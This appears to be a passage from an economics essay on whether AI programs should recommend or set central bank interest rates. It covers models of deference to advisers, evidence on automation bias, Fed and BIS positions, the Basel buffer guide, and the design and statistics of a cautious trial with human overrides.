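Their model, written about firms, fits a committee with a program for an adviser. The committee works out the best rate for itself with probability E, and the program finds a good rate with probability e. If the committee knows the best rate, it chooses it. If only the program has an answer, the committee approves that. If neither does, the rate stays where it is. With a simple cost of effort, the committee's payoff is

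E + (1 − E)eα − ½E²

where α measures how closely the program's choices match what the committee wants, and the best decision is worth 1. Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives E = 1 − αe. The better and more agreeable the program, the less work the committee does on its own account.

With a mediocre program, where e is 0.5 and α is 0.6, the committee works out its own answer 70 percent of the time, and the program's proposal settles 15 percent of meetings. If e and α both rise to 0.9, the committee works out its own answer only 19 percent of the time and the program's proposal settles 73 percent of meetings, even though the committee's legal powers are unchanged.

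Danielsson and Uthemann similarly argue that a strictly advisory role for AI at financial authorities "will not be sustainable", because officials will come to trust the system and depend on it until they have no other source of advice. They expect AI to take over higher-level functions "by stealth", since it is cheaper and performs better.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, though, a committee can be right to defer to a good adviser, because checking it less often saves effort the committee can use elsewhere. Deference becomes a problem if the committee overestimates e, the chance that the adviser is informed, or α, how closely the adviser's preferences match its own. A committee setting interest rates has little chance to discover such an error, because a bad decision can take a year to show. One of the model's arguments for handing over formal authority also doesn't apply to a program. A firm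 may gain by promising not to overrule human subordinates, because they work less hard if they expect to be overruled, but that expectation doesn't affect how a program performs.

### How people treat algorithmic advice

Much of the recent evidence on deference comes from studies of doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases and a chatbot's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnosis, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors who received sound advice.

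In a European Commission experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so human oversight did not filter out the bias.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one of the growths they were looking for in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it supports Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction, because people who have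 lost the skill to check advice can't easily go back to deciding alone.

Other studies point the opposite way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault led a child welfare hotline's program to show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff, who could see other information about each family, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault. The Kentucky judges mentioned earlier drifted back to their old habits rather than growing more trusting.

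People also overrule good advice. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent, though both came largely from the same X-ray. Rate-setters could easily make that second mistake, since the program and the staff would be using the same inflation figures. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination improved on people's results where they had outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI had been better.

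The Fed's policymakers have a poor record when they depart from their staff's forecasts. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, compared the committee's economic forecasts from 1979 to 2001 with those its staff had already given it. Anyone who had both should have put almost no weight on the committee's forecasts of inflation and unemployment. This suggests that members should be slow to override a staff forecast, though it doesn't show that they chose bad interest rates, since that choice also involves values.

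None of these settings is much like a rate decision. A caseworker with hundreds of files has a strong reason to accept the program's answer and move on. The FOMC has about six weeks per decision, a large staff and the world's financial press watching, so its members are unlikely to stop paying attention. Budget cuts are more likely than inattention to leave a program in control. If a central bank cut its forecasting staff after five good years with a program, a member who doubted the program in the sixth year would have no human forecast to compare with it. Keeping a separate human forecast would be expensive, and would look wasteful for as long as the program did well.

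### Where central banks stand

In June 2024 the BIS said that AI should not replace people in setting interest rates. In its chapter on AI that month, it nevertheless told central banks to "raise their game" as users of the technology, and described AI as "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". The part about logical reasoning is out of date in 2026, so the case for keeping people in charge now needs other grounds, such as accountability.

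The BIS also wanted central banks to share data and AI tools. Sharing would save money, but it could conflict with Danielsson and Uthemann's advice to run several different systems.

In practice, learning systems are used only at the first two degrees in the table. The European Central Bank, for example, uses machine learning to forecast inflation. Michele Bullock, governor of Australia's central bank, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy. Warsh predicted in October 2026 that AI would change how monetary policy is conducted, but he was referring to forecasts and gave no date beyond "not so long from now".

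One of Warsh's five task forces deals with AI, but it has no instructions to consider whether a program should recommend or set the policy rate. The Federal Reserve (2026) named the task forces' leaders in July and said that their findings would go to the FOMC. The AI group, officially the task force on productivity and jobs, has three leaders: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), the group is to assess AI's effects on the economy and what they mean for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. Another task force will look for better and faster data, and it has no instructions to consider automated rate setting either.

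The productivity group was still examining the question on 21 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Warsh has warned that some of the five groups may miss their year-end deadline (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

At the group's hearing in San Francisco on 16 November, Andreessen previewed his argument that regulation will keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, so growth may hardly rise. The company heads who spoke were more optimistic. Max Levchin of the lender Affirm said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Warsh told the hearing that Fed staff had begun modelling several possible outcomes, including one in which AI disappoints (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).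 He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts".

In remarks quoted by FedScoop, Warsh assured a member of Congress that the Fed, not the task force, would make the decisions: "We're not outsourcing anything." The Fed does keep formal authority, but anyone who persuades the committee that AI has raised the neutral rate has some real authority over the result. The Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) objected that the task force's members all have financial ties to the AI industry. The same worry would apply to a company that supplied a central bank with a forecasting model.

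### Follow the formula or explain

Bank regulators have tried a published default for more than a decade, without any learning system. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, created a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The committee also supplied a guide to its size. Take the ratio of private credit to GDP and subtract its long-run trend. If this gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide is zero. If it is 10 or more, the guide is 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets. In between,

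guide = 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8

so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent. National authorities may depart from the guide, and EU law makes them publish it every quarter alongside their own decision and the reasons for it.

Authorities have often followed the guide, but mostly when doing so required no action. For years after 2008, credit in much of Europe was below its trend, so the guide was zero and most authorities set the buffer at zero. Where there was more room to differ, regulators often departed from the guide. In 2016 credit was more than 10 points above its trend in both Canada and China, but neither country had a buffer in force. In 2017 the Bank of England raised its buffer to 1 percent although the guide was zero, and it now aims for 2 percent in ordinary times.

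The Bank of England had a good reason to depart from the guide. The boom before 2008 had pushed up the estimated trend, so the guide would have stayed at zero long after lending recovered. But an authority can reuse such a reason every quarter, and if it does, the formula no longer works as a default.

In November 2015 the US House of Representatives voted 241 to 185 for the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, which would have required the Federal Reserve to choose a rule for setting interest rates. Within 48 hours of each policy meeting, the Fed would have had to send Congress its rule and explain how it differed from a reference rule described in the bill. The bill put the reference rule in words, but it was Taylor's 1993 formula with the same coefficients. The Fed could have departed from its own rule when market conditions changed, if it explained why, and the Government Accountability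 Office would have checked its compliance. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, opposed the bill, and it died in the Senate.

On the assumptions used earlier, the reference rule would have given 6.7 percent in September 2026, while the committee chose about 3.9 percent. Explaining a gap of nearly three points at every meeting would have put great pressure on the committee or, more probably, become a routine paragraph, as with the Basel guide. People will treat a departure from a default as news only if the default is right most of the time.

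### A cautious trial

A central bank that wanted to move beyond forecasts could start with a trial like this one:

1. For two years, the program calculates a rate before each meeting. The bank seals the answer, publishing only its digital fingerprint, and members don't see it until they have voted. The bank publishes it after the meeting.
2. The bank fixes the method of scoring, and the weight on unemployment, before the first meeting.
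3. If the program passes, its rate becomes the default, but it may move the rate by no more than 25 basis points per meeting.
4. A majority of the committee may override it. Those who vote to do so sign a written reason, which the bank publishes the same day.
5. If data are missing or the program fails a check, a fallback rule applies.

Sealing keeps members working out their own answers, which protects E in Aghion and Tirole's model. It also stops them from drifting towards the program's number. The protection is incomplete, because everyone knows the program's last recommendation by the next meeting. If it recommended 4¼ percent in October and the committee chose less, members and traders will remember that in December.

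The program's advice is hard to score because only the committee's rate takes effect, so nobody sees what the program's rate would have done. The bank can instead have the program forecast inflation and unemployment at several possible rates, then score the forecast for the rate the committee chose. The committee would submit its own forecasts at the same time. This measures how well each side predicts the economy, which is only part of choosing a rate well.

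The cap limits the damage from any one mistake. It would also have made the program nearly useless in 2022, when the Fed raised its rate by 4¼ points over seven meetings. At 25 basis points per meeting, the program could have raised the rate by only 1¾ points, and the committee would have had to override it at six of the seven. In calm years the risk is slow drift, since eight errors of 25 basis points in the same direction add up to two points. A second limit would help, such as requiring a committee vote once the program has moved the rate by 75 basis points in one direction.

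A capped version of Taylor's formula would be a risky fallback. Starting from the rate before the September 2026 rise, it would have produced twelve quarter-point rises in a row on the same data. Holding the rate is safer for a few weeks, but it would have been a poor choice in March 2020, when the Fed cut by one and a half points at two emergency meetings. So the fallback should probably be to hold the rate and call the committee together within a day or two.

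### What sixteen meetings could reveal

Two years, or 16 meetings, would be enough to expose a badly faulty program. If it produced an absurd recommendation at one meeting in ten, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent. If the fault appeared at one meeting in a hundred, the chance would be 15 percent. Seeing no absurd recommendations in all 16 meetings would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 17 percent.

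The trial would also show how often the program and the committee disagreed, whether the data arrived on time and whether the staff could explain the results to members, none of which a central bank can learn from a simulation.

Comparing a program's advice with policymakers' decisions at 16 meetings would show little about who was right. Suppose the two agreed at 12 of the meetings. If economists later sided with the program in three of the four disputes, that would be weak evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads 31 percent of the time. Even if they sided with it in all four, the result could be luck, since four tosses all give heads 6 percent of the time.

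Forecasts give a few more comparisons. Suppose the bank compares next-quarter inflation forecasts from all 16 meetings and treats them as independent. The program would have to win 13 of the 16 comparisons for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if it had a 65 percent chance of winning each one, it would reach 13 wins only about 13 percent of the time. Year-ahead forecasts matter more to a rate-setter, but the outcomes for about half of them would still be unknown when the trial ended, and the rest would cover overlapping periods.

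As the earlier calculation of 174 years implies, the trial couldn't establish that the program set better rates than the committee. A central bank should therefore say in advance what counts as passing, and it can ask for little more than no serious faults and forecasts that aren't clearly worse. Whether that justifies a default depends on how much the bank hopes to gain by committing itself.

### How overrides weaken commitment

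An override protects the country from a faulty program, but it also reopens the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Return to the example in which the target is 2 percent and officials who want extra output end up producing inflation of 3 percent. Suppose the program always delivers 2 percent, but people think there is a probability p that officials will override it in any given year. Officials who do so choose the inflation that minimises their own loss, which works out at 2 + πe/3, where πe is what people expected. Expected inflation is then

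πe = 2(1 − p) + p(2 + πe/3) = 6/(3 − p)

| Chance of an override | Expected inflation | Output gap if the program decides | Inflation if officials override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | – |
| 25 percent | 2.18 | −0.18 | 2.73 |
| 50 percent | 2.40 | −0.40 | 2.80 |
| 100 percent | 3.00 | – | 3.00 |

The damage occurs even in years when nobody overrides the program. If there is a 50 percent chance of an override, workers and firms set wages and prices expecting 2.4 percent inflation. If the program then delivers 2 percent, output falls 0.4 points below its sustainable level. The program would look too harsh, giving officials another reason to override it.

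The harm comes from overrides meant to raise output. If people believed that officials would step in only when a bank was failing or a data series had broken, and would otherwise aim for 2 percent themselves, expected inflation would stay at 2 percent. Signed and published reasons help people tell the two kinds of override apart, and so would a rule that any override lapses after one meeting unless the committee renews it. But a committee that wanted lower rates before an election could probably find a respectable reason, and after two years the public might have only three or four overrides to judge by.
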